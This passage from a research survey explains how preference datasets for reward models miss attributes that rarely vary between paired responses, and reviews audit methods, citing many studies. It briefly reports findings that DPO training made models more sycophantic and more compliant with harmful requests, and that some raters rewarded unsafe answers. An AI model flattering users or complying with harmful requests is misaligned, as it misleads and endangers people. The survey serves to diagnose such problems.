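An earlier experiment came closer to holding an attribute constant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of facts and three sizes of the Pythia language model. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and they removed the political examples they found. They then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left.

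These reward models were not indifferent to politics, but the cause is uncertain. True statements and left-leaning ones may share a style, though a simple model that looked only at short sequences of words reproduced the pattern for only one of the four datasets. The leaning was strong for labour unions and reversed for the death penalty, which would fit a network whose representation of truth overlaps with political positions on some topics. Fulay and colleagues left the question open, and they note that the language model that wrote the political statements may have introduced its own biases.

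Dialect may be another nearly constant attribute, since both responses in a typical pair are probably in standard English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used automatic rules to rewrite benchmark responses in African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested scored the standard versions higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. But with pairs of texts written by people, only six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. Awkward rewriting may therefore explain part of the first result. The split in the second result suggests that each model has its own leaning, in a direction that is hard to predict.

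### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

Two reward models trained by the same process can have different leanings. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. They found examples in image recognition, language processing and medicine, where changing only the random seed could change how a model behaved in deployment. An attribute that never varies creates the same problem for reward models. Developers normally test a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source, where the attribute is also constant, so the model's leaning doesn't affect its measured accuracy.

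In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect directly. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. On assistant dialogues, the 25 largest reward models averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of those disagreements may have been near-ties, but reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the winning responses significantly lower scores than the model that had picked them. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely, so chance events in pretraining had a lasting effect.

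Newer work supports this. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained from the same Gemma base on the same preference data gave substantially different scores to the same responses, and that the differences were more than constant offsets. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 450 cases where ten open reward models disagreed most, and used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The models' agreement with the judge ranged from 25% to 92%, and the resulting ranking differed substantially from that of RewardBench 2. Each case sets two disagreeing models against each other, so average agreement should be near 50%, and a score of 25% doesn't mean that a model is usually wrong.

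Combining several reward models can reduce leanings that vary by chance. Eisenstein and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, with and without subtracting the standard deviation to penalise responses that the models score differently. Both methods worked better when the models had different pretraining seeds than when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. But if every model in the group has the same leaning, it doesn't make their scores differ, so the penalty doesn't correct it. In the same experiments, assistants trained against such groups still overused formulaic answer formats. A group of reward models that all started from Gemma would presumably share its leaning towards communion.

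### When "indifferent" is the right word

A reward model can fit the preference pairs equally well whatever weight it gives a constant attribute, so we have to measure whether it is indifferent to that attribute. One can write pairs of responses that differ only in the attribute, for many prompts, and compare their scores. The model is indifferent if the differences are all small compared with the usual gap between chosen and rejected responses. An average difference near zero isn't enough, because the model might add two points for considering a neighbour in one conversation and subtract two in another.

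The reward model is most plausibly indifferent to consequences that don't show in the text. Two replies about the drums with the same wording get the same score, even if one user ends up in a feud with the neighbour and the other makes friends with them. But the score can still correlate with such a consequence, as with the draft letter that pleases raters and makes a formal complaint more likely.

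## Why do the responses shown to raters share so many traits?

Two responses can differ in an attribute only if their source produces it sometimes but not always. In most preference datasets, a language model writes both responses, and chat models produce some attributes almost every time. If a model nearly always answers the question about the drums with practical steps for the user, both responses in nearly every pair will contain practical steps.

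### Where the two responses come from

The simplest way to get two responses for raters to compare is to sample one model twice. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different texts.

Developers often collect responses from newer versions of the model as training goes on. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this for HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chat with an assistant and choose between two responses at every turn. The first 86,000 comparisons came from a single 52-billion-parameter model, which behaved much like an ordinary language model prompted with examples of good dialogues. The next 54,000 came mostly from best-of-16 sampling, using a reward model trained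 on the first batch to pick the best response. The last 22,000 included responses from RLHF-trained models, which the team updated about once a week for five weeks. Keeping the best of 16 responses raises quality, but the responses kept also tend to share the traits that the early reward model scored highly.

The responses can also come from a pool of different models. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 models. The system sent each opening message to four models chosen at random, and participants rated the answers on a slider. Every later turn offered two samples from the highest-rated model. Of the 27,172 rated turns, 8,011 were opening ones, so in about 70% of turns the candidates came from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that these later responses were more similar in style and content, and that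 participants' scores for them were closer together.

### Why raising the temperature changes words more than values

The usual way to make samples differ more is to raise the temperature T, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

P(token i) ∝ exp(zᵢ / T)

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i. At a temperature close to 0, the model almost always picks the top token, and at a higher temperature it picks less likely tokens more often. Some of the models in PRISM had a default temperature of 0, and Kirk and colleagues raised it to 1 because two responses differed too little at the defaults.

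Suppose a user writes "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", and the model opens with "Of course" 60% of the time, "Sure" 36% and "Maybe" 4%. Only "Maybe" leads towards a reminder that work comes first. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changes these to about 53%, 38% and 9%, so most variation is still between two openings that mean the same thing. Even after "Maybe", the model can return to its usual advice, because the values in an answer depend on many words together, while temperature acts on one token at a time. A higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely at every later token, which limits how far anyone can raise it.

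In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) print four answers GPT-4o gave to this same message at temperature 1. All four begin "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. The team also compared temperatures from 0 to 1 across many models and found no consistent relation between temperature and the range of values the answers expressed.

### Limits that apply before anyone votes

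Instructions to the models can fix further attributes. PRISM's models had to answer in around 50 words, with a hard cap of 256 tokens. Kirk and colleagues wanted to stop length from swaying the ratings, spare participants from fatigue and save money. But 50 words leave room for only two or three suggestions about the drums, and the neighbour's reasons for practising in the evening would probably be among the first things left out. The limit narrowed the range of lengths but didn't make length constant. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on the PRISM ratings, and it became more verbose.

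Instructions to raters matter too, because each choice determines how the conversation continues. For the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses. This explored the model's weaknesses thoroughly but steered conversations away from good answers. Bai and colleagues had hoped for an assistant that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". Beyond the first turn, the data didn't show what such a response looks like. Early versions of the trained assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response rather than the more harmful one.

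Filtering removes variation after raters vote. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest level of preference. This makes the labels less noisy, but it also removes the close calls, where a minor attribute is most likely to decide the choice.

### What 15,000 people preferred and what 21 models wrote

Zhang and colleagues tested whether candidate responses cover what people want. They focused on two dimensions of values that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first contrasts traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, with secular-rational values, which give more weight to reason and individual choice. The second contrasts survival values (economic and physical security) with self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance and participation in decisions).

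The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, a wedding toast or help talking to one's mother. Every prompt came with four answers. Three were hand-picked, one for each end of a value dimension and one for a balanced position between them, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest gender roles or individualism.

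Each choice scored 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one. Averaging these scores gave each person a position on both dimensions. In all five countries most people were near the middle, but many leaned clearly in each direction. People differed widely within each country, but the countries looked much alike.

The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts 20 times each at temperature 1. A judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one that people had seen. The judge was right on 80% to 91% of the hand-labelled answers, depending on language and dimension. In English, almost every model's average was on the secular-rational side of one dimension and the self-expression side of the other. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture, and say in summary that the models' answers match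 41% of human preference scores.

The 41% figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. These people's average positions are within the models' range, but that doesn't mean they would be satisfied with a model's answer. The models also leaned this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values.

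Zhang and colleagues left out of their main analysis every case in which someone picked the default Llama answer, because that answer usually had secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave those values two of the four options. People picked it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. When these choices are included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, so the match with the models would probably be higher than 41%, although many people in every country still lean towards survival values. The default answer's popularity also suggests that many people like the usual style of chat models, or care more about other qualities than about these two dimensions. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score differently.

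What a rater would see in one set of candidates is the more direct measure for preference data. Zhang and colleagues drew four answers per prompt from each model at temperature 1. On average, only 15% of these sets of four contained at least one answer with traditional values, and 30% contained at least one with survival values.

These figures give a rough idea of how often two responses would differ. If each answer had the same chance q of being traditional, then 1 − (1 − q)⁴ = 0.15, so q is about 4%. In about 8% of pairs (2 × 0.04 × 0.96), one response would be traditional and the other not. The same calculation gives about 16% for survival values. If traditional answers cluster on a few prompts, the share of pairs that differ could be much lower, since both answers to those prompts would often be traditional. Both attributes therefore vary, but rarely. Feature-level audits can measure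 these shares directly in a dataset.

### What models learned from three versions of PRISM

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether models could learn these values from ordinary candidate responses. They used the opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses: four samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the original responses from 21 models, and four deliberately different responses from Llama 3.3 70B. Each time, a GPT-4o judge rather than human raters chose the response that best expressed one target value, such as traditional values. On 120 comparisons the team labelled by hand, the judge scored 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension.

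The team applied four alignment methods to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

- prompt steering, which puts ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt;
- supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers;
- DPO, after supervised fine-tuning;
- GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also after supervised fine-tuning, with the judge supplying the reward.

The same judge then compared the adapted model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means that the model had learned nothing. These are the results for DPO with the smaller model:

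| Target value | One model, ordinary samples | 21 models, original PRISM | One model, four different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Across the three fine-tuning methods and both models, win rates ranged from 43% to 68% with the two ordinary versions of PRISM, and from 55% to 96% with the deliberately varied one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from ordinary samples. It would be more accurate to say that they learn them weakly, since some win rates, such as 68% for self-expression, are well above chance. Prompt steering gained less from the varied data, and for survival values the smaller model did worse with the varied data (43%) than with the original PRISM responses (49%).

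The results were most likely weak because the judge often saw no difference in values between the candidates. The procedure then picked a winner arbitrarily, which added noise to the labels. But noise may not fully explain the results, because DPO had nearly 15,000 training pairs, and a linear model could detect a strong preference even if only 15% of them had a meaningful label. A neural network may need a clearer signal, which would fit Xie and colleagues' finding that similar pairs produce weak gradients.

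Comparing the datasets under the same judge reduces the problem of using that judge for both labels and evaluation. But the judge chose by a single value, whereas a human rater also weighs accuracy, tone and length. If the judge's choices between ordinary candidates barely convey a preference, people's choices probably won't convey it any better. The success with varied candidates is weaker evidence about human raters, because their choices would contain less information about each value.

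### Asking one model for four different answers

Zhang and colleagues got the varied responses by prompting the model to write four at once "that represent diverse values", instead of sampling four times independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another answer of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither.

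The models evidently could write such answers but rarely did so by default. With this instruction, one of GPT-4o's four replies to the procrastinating user says a chat might be another way to delay, and another defends slowing down as valuable in itself. A single model with the instruction also produced better training data than 21 models without it, so adding models to the pool is a poor substitute for asking for variety.

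The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn, three of the four candidates come from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth is Llama's default answer. In later turns, all four come from negatively correlated sampling. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. Raters had to know some English, and the team recruited fewer older and less educated people than it had wanted, though balanced subsets correct for age, gender and ethnicity.

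The method varies whatever the generating model associates with "diverse values". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they showed an improvement only for the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Four answers about the drums might range from asserting one's rights to keeping the peace, so they would differ in consideration for the neighbour. An attribute that the model doesn't associate with values, such as how much the user will rely on the assistant next time, could easily stay the same in all four.

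### Do repeated rounds narrow the variation further?

When a developer collects new comparisons from the latest policy, earlier rounds of training affect which responses appear. Suppose 20% of a model's answers open with a gentle question and the rest with advice, and the reward model scores the advice 1.5 higher. With β = 1, one round of ideal training divides the odds of a gentle opening by about 4.5, which reduces its share to 5%. A second round, with the new policy as the reference model, reduces it to about 1%. The share of pairs with one opening of each kind falls from 32% to 10% and then to 2%. Training on a strong preference therefore removes most of the variation that revealed it, so later raters will have few chances to correct the reward model if it was wrong about gentle openings.

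Bai and colleagues worried about this effect. RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy, making its output more predictable, so they showed crowdworkers several snapshots of the model at once. Later measurements support this concern. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that entropy fell continuously during RLHF, and *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) finds that the diversity of OLMo-2-7B's answers fell at every stage, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning.

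Much of the loss of diversity can happen before preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models with the same three training stages. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the "Think" line and 38% in the "Instruct" line, where DPO caused the larger collapse. On PRISM prompts, the Think line lost 78%, one of its steepest declines, which the study attributes to learning from only two teacher models. But DPO slightly increased diversity on some mathematics and coding tasks, and reinforcement learning increased it on most tasks in the Think line.

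The clearest evidence about pairs comes from self-rewarding training, in which a model writes several responses, scores them itself and then runs DPO on the best and worst. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3.1 8B through four rounds of this training. The chosen and rejected responses became steadily more similar, and the gap between the scores GPT-4o-mini gave them shrank ninefold. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the DPO gradient, like the one Xie and colleagues derived for reward models, so the training signal fades as the responses converge.

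Their remedy is to take the rejected responses from the original model and the chosen ones from a temporary, further-trained model. With the same computing budget, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat quality, from 19.7% to 29.4%. The method restores the difference in quality between the two responses, but if both models ignore the neighbour, the pairs still won't differ in that respect.

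Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, used GPT-4o to infer which features, such as conciseness or tone, explained the preferences in each round. With two standard methods, the mix of features moved further from the original over successive rounds. Their fix assigns target features to each new prompt in the original proportions and describes them to the model in a system prompt. This keeps the features on a fixed list in use, but can't protect any that are missing from the list.

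These studies show that repeated training often narrows variation, though how much depends on the task and the training stage. Most measure general similarity between texts, but a model could lose variety in phrasing and keep variety in values, or the reverse.

### What similar pairs are good for

Pairs of similar responses do at least match what the current policy writes, and a reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives this as a reason for collecting new comparisons in every round.

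Bai and colleagues found that later pairs were harder to tell apart. Their final reward model picked the preferred response in 74% of held-out pairs from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. They saw this as a good sign, because a model could learn finer distinctions among high-quality answers from the later data. In a controlled test, they trained one assistant on 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another on an equal number drawn evenly from all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on all three, though part of the gain may have come from the mixture being more varied than the first batch alone.

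Kim and colleagues combine both ideas. They found that when two responses are too similar, judging between them is hard and performance suffers, so they generate each response with a different system prompt. Over successive rounds they make those prompts more alike, so training moves from easy comparisons to hard ones.

Training on similar pairs can also have unintended effects. *AIPO* (2024) reports that chosen and rejected responses generated by the model itself are much more alike than those from other sources, and that repeated DPO on them led to longer and less informative answers. It argues that forcing a model to separate two very similar, highly probable responses can make the gradient too large, whereas Wang and colleagues expect the gradient to vanish. Both accounts attribute the problem to pairs that don't clearly differ in what the training is meant to improve.

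Similarity between responses is helpful when they differ only in something that matters, as in two answers about the drums that are identical except for a sentence about the neighbour. But two samples from the same policy usually give the same advice and differ only in incidental wording.

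## How can one measure which attributes differ between chosen and rejected responses?

Preference datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many to read, so researchers look for the differences automatically. Most methods start from the pairs and work out what tends to differ. A few start from a list of attributes and check each one, which is slower but can reveal attributes that never vary.

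### Learning the differences from the data

Movva and colleagues call their method WIMHF, after the title of their paper. It uses the raters' choices only in its last step.

An embedding model first turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one response's list from the other's cancels most of what they share, such as the topic, and gives a vector d that represents how the two differ.

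Nobody can read d directly, so the team trains a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code as closely as it can. Here the code has 32 numbers:

d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

The directions v are the same for the whole dataset, while the values z describe one pair. "Sparse" means most of the z values are zero. On average, only four of the 32 are active in a pair, so the reconstruction works best when each direction represents a difference that recurs across many pairs. The sign of z shows which response has more of the feature. For the two answers about the drums, one value might be large because only response A gives concrete steps, and another because only A contains a letter. Both answers leave out the neighbour, so no value would reflect that omission.

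Next, to name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes the difference in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then judges 300 other pairs against that description. The team keeps the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its z values.

Finally, a logistic regression relates each feature to the raters' choices:

P(rater picks A) = σ(α + β_j·z_j + γ·ℓ)

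Here ℓ is the difference in word count. Without this term, a feature such as "gives examples" could seem popular only because raters like longer answers. The team converts β_j into the change in win rate between pairs where B has more of the feature and pairs where A does, with the difference in length held fixed.

The named features are the dataset's measurable preferences, and those that also predict choices are its expressed preferences. For example, in 25% of Chatbot Arena pairs, the two responses differ in whether they give a brief answer with no extra explanation, but this has almost no effect on which response wins once length is controlled. Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can check them before paying anyone to choose between the responses.

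### Seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, the Tülu 3 mixture, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on harmful requests. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding.

To see how much the features explain, they compared the features with a reward model trained on the same choices. They scored both by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the five datasets in this test, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over chance on average, with 93% for Chatbot Arena, 77% for PRISM and only 30% for HH-RLHF. Even a classifier that used the full embeddings recovered only about half of the gain in HH-RLHF. The embeddings evidently lacked much of what swayed those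 raters, so the feature list for HH-RLHF leaves out a good deal that does vary.

The features also matched some of the reasons raters gave. In Community Alignment, 60% of the written explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random.

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked raters to start conversations about values, but the two datasets can measure preferences about different attributes. In PRISM, the responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. In Community Alignment, they differ in what they recommend: luxury or budget options, practical steps or a change of mindset, optimism or criticism, and sustainability (which raters strongly disfavoured). Community Alignment also has a feature that PRISM lacks, "promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority",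 which is active in 20% of pairs and raises the win rate by 17 percentage points. Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to how each project generated its responses, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models learn traditional values poorly from ordinary samples.

About four of the 32 features are active in each pair, so the average feature is active in about one pair in eight, whatever the dataset contains. The percentages therefore show which differences are common relative to others in the same dataset, but they can't show that one dataset varies more than another overall.

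### Refusals

Refusal varies within pairs in several datasets, but raters treat it very differently.

| Dataset | Feature | Active in | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the user's request | 16% | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | 9% | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | 27% | −34 |
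| PRISM | won't express opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 |

Refusing was the most unpopular feature in Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where it was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly appropriate. The other response was often sexual or otherwise harmful, and raters almost always picked it. Raters of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF tended to prefer refusals, so a developer who mixes these datasets with Chatbot Arena trains on conflicting preferences.

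The team then swapped the labels of the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no significant loss on the other questions. Swapping the labels could work only because the two responses in each pair already differed in refusal.

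### Predicting what a model will learn

A difference that predicts raters' choices doesn't necessarily change a model trained on them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using Dolci, an open dataset from the OLMo models' training pipeline. They also used a sparse autoencoder, but trained it on the internal activations of a Llama model as it processed general chat and web text. Its features therefore correspond to concepts that the Llama model already represents. They then grouped features that tend to occur together.

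For each pair i and feature g, the pipeline records b = 1 if the feature is active only in the chosen response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 if in both or neither. Averaging b over a group of related features m gives a score u for each pair. The pipeline also sorts the pairs into clusters by the concepts that appear in either response, and computes

Δ(k, m) = average of u in cluster k − average of u in all other pairs

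A large positive Δ means raters favour concept m in cluster k more than elsewhere. The subtraction removes general tendencies, such as chosen responses activating more features because they are longer, but it would also hide a preference that is equally strong everywhere. To filter out chance results, the team keeps only effects with the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

A variant of the test groups pairs by what the prompt is about. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless ones.

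Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes across concepts (R² = 0.9), or 58% when they grouped pairs by prompt. Many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were harder to detect. They used prompts from Dolci to generate the answers and the same autoencoder for both the predictions and the measurements, so the fit might be weaker for new kinds of prompts.

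The pipeline flagged pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request and, as this predicted, the trained model refused fewer harmful requests than before DPO. The same happened in other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These models also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO seems to have made them more compliant in general. The pipeline also correctly predicted four narrower changes: more flattery in answers to speculative physics questions, more invented links on sensitive topics, more questionable fan fiction, and a better ability to recognise which benchmark a question came from.

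Flattery outside physics was harder to change. The model was already sycophantic before DPO, and the team found few other pairs in Dolci that clearly involved sycophancy. They subtracted a penalty λ·s from the reward, where s measures how sycophantic a response is. Raising λ only brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before DPO, and a very large λ reduced accuracy on other tasks. The penalty may have had limited effect because it cancels whenever both responses in a pair are equally sycophantic, however large λ is.

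### Asking a language model, or just counting

A simpler approach is to ask a language model what differs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) shows a model one pair at a time, along with the rater's choice, and asks for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges near-duplicates, then asks a model which response each principle would favour in every pair. It keeps the principles that agree with the raters more often than they disagree. One principle favours responses that emphasise neutrality over information. It applied to 46% of pairs in PRISM, 10% in Chatbot Arena and 2% in AlpacaEval. Where it applied, it matched the rater's choice 58% of the time in PRISM and 41% in Chatbot Arena.

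By default, the method discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs, so it removes most rare attributes even when they vary. Findeis and colleagues also caution that several sets of principles can explain the same choices equally well. Movva and colleagues compared the method's top ten principles with the top ten features from their own method on each of five datasets. With length controlled, 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also did not include the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, eight of the ten were significant for each method.

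Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected responses in each of 200 pairs per dataset. They sorted these differences using a fixed list of 11 relevant features, such as truthfulness, and 21 irrelevant ones, such as sarcasm. Only 36% to 43% of the differences were relevant and favoured the chosen response. DPO on one of these datasets changed the model's answers in much the same mix of ways that the chosen responses differed from the rejected ones.

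The paper's title refers to a score for the quality of a pair:

DCRM = (σ(r_c − r_r) − 0.5) / (edit distance + difference in log-probability + 1)

The numerator uses scores from an existing reward model, and the denominator measures how different the texts are. Across datasets, a higher average DCRM correlated with a larger improvement in chat quality after training (a correlation of 0.59). But a difference between two responses can raise DCRM only if it affects the existing reward model's scores. If consideration for the neighbour doesn't affect those scores, a pair that differs only in that respect has a DCRM of zero, and a developer who selects pairs by DCRM would discard it.

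Simple counts take even less work, but they are easy to misread. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF contained a refusal, and concluded that refusal hardly distinguishes them. (The rate seems too high for outright refusals, so their indicator may also pick up apologies or hedging.) Let a be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response refuses, and b the share in which only the rejected one does. The two overall rates differ by a − b, so equal rates mean only that a equals b. With both rates at about 72.5%, the share of pairs that differ, a + b, could be anything from 0 to 55%.

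Opposite preferences can also cancel out. HH-RLHF raters disliked both answers that went along with violent or illegal requests and answers that deflected instead of being direct, so a refusal could be chosen in one conversation and rejected in another. In Oprea and Bâra's experiments, adding the refusal indicator to a reward model raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.76, which suggests that refusal carries some information in context. Toxicity scores were close to zero for nearly all responses, with more extreme values among the rejected ones, and adding these scores raised the AUC to 0.80.

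### What a list of differences leaves out

WIMHF can't produce a feature for an attribute that never differs, because its autoencoder has nothing to reconstruct. A language model that lists the differences between two answers won't mention the neighbour if both answers ignore them. If asked what both answers lack, the model could list endless things, and its reply would depend on which ones it rated as important. The list of possible omissions has to come from outside the pairs, whether a person or a model writes it.

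The pipeline in *Anatomy of Post-Training* is a partial exception, since its features come from general text and can include concepts that never vary in Dolci. But it ranks concepts by how strongly raters favour or disfavour them, so a constant concept ends up at the bottom, along with concepts that often differ between responses but on which raters are evenly split. Counting how often b is non-zero would separate the two cases.

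Movva and colleagues also used a list that came partly from outside each dataset. They chose 12 features, mostly ones that had emerged from individual datasets, and had a language model look for them in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. They found that flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and hurt it in HH-RLHF. But they left out any feature that occurred in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs, and these rare features matter most in a search for attributes that never vary.

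Ready-made lists exist. *JudgeProfile* (2026) has 87 attributes in 14 families, and its judges say which response shows more of each one, separately from which is better. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compiled a list of personality traits from earlier research, online discussions and automatic methods, and they call it "necessarily incomplete". For each trait, a language model picks the response that shows it more, or answers "both" or "neither". The toolkit then computes

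strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows the trait more. Cohen's κ measures how far the trait agrees with the raters' choices beyond chance, on a scale from −1 to 1. Strength combines the two, and in Chatbot Arena it was 0.17 for structured formatting and −0.05 for refusal. Refusal's strength is small because few pairs differ in it, although raters strongly dislike refusal in those pairs. A strength of zero can mean that the trait never differs or that raters don't care about it, so a search for traits that never vary has to report relevance separately. It also has to record whether both responses in a pair have the trait or neither does, since a trait that every response has and one that no response has both produce only ties.

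### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs of everyday advice in English and Spanish, and draws 200 pairs at random. The developer lists six attributes and has a language model mark which of them each of the 400 responses has. The figures below are invented.

| Attribute | Both responses have it | Neither has it | Only one has it | Present in | Differs in | Wins when only one has it |
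|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | 90 | 30 | 80 | 65% of responses | 40% of pairs | 56 of 80 |
| Draft letter or message | 20 | 120 | 60 | 25% | 30% | 42 of 60 |
| Clarifying question | 10 | 150 | 40 | 15% | 20% | 20 of 40 |
| Polite tone | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | – |
| Written in Spanish | 60 | 140 | 0 | 30% | 0% | – |
| Considers other people affected | 0 | 198 | 2 | 0.5% | 1% | 1 of 2 |

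Numbered steps are both measurable and expressed, because responses with them win 70% of the time against responses without them. Clarifying questions are measurable, but raters split evenly on them. With only 40 pairs, the true win rate could be between about 35% and 65%, and raters may like these questions in some conversations and dislike them in others.

The two responses in a pair never differ in politeness or in whether they are in Spanish, so the choices can't show whether raters prefer either attribute, even though 30% of the responses are in Spanish. WIMHF would list neither attribute. It would probably also miss consideration for others, which differs in only two pairs.

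Draft letters seem as popular as numbered steps, but the two may often appear together. Suppose that in 57 of the 60 pairs where only one response has a letter, that response is also the only one with numbered steps. Then only 26 pairs differ in one attribute but not the other (3 in the letter and 23 in the steps), and raters may care about just one of the two. The developer should therefore check how the differences correlate as well as how often each occurs.

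If no pair in a sample of 200 differs in an attribute, up to about 1.5% of pairs in the full dataset could still differ (roughly 3 divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence). In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that would be 1,500 pairs, enough to measure a fairly strong preference. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes a sample of about 3,000 pairs. Up to 100 pairs in the full dataset might still differ, which would give a standard error of at least 0.2 for the attribute's weight.

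The judge's mistakes matter most for rare attributes. If it wrongly marks 2% of responses as considering other people, about 4% of pairs will appear to differ even if none do. That is eight pairs in this sample, more than the two in the table. Eight is few enough for someone to read them all. The judge could also overlook the attribute. To test for this, the developer can write responses that clearly consider the neighbour, mix them in, and see how many the judge finds.

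All six attributes in the table are visible in the text, but the judge could only guess at a consequence such as a feud with the neighbour. To measure consequences like that, the developer would need to follow up with users, or at least forecast what each response is likely to lead to.

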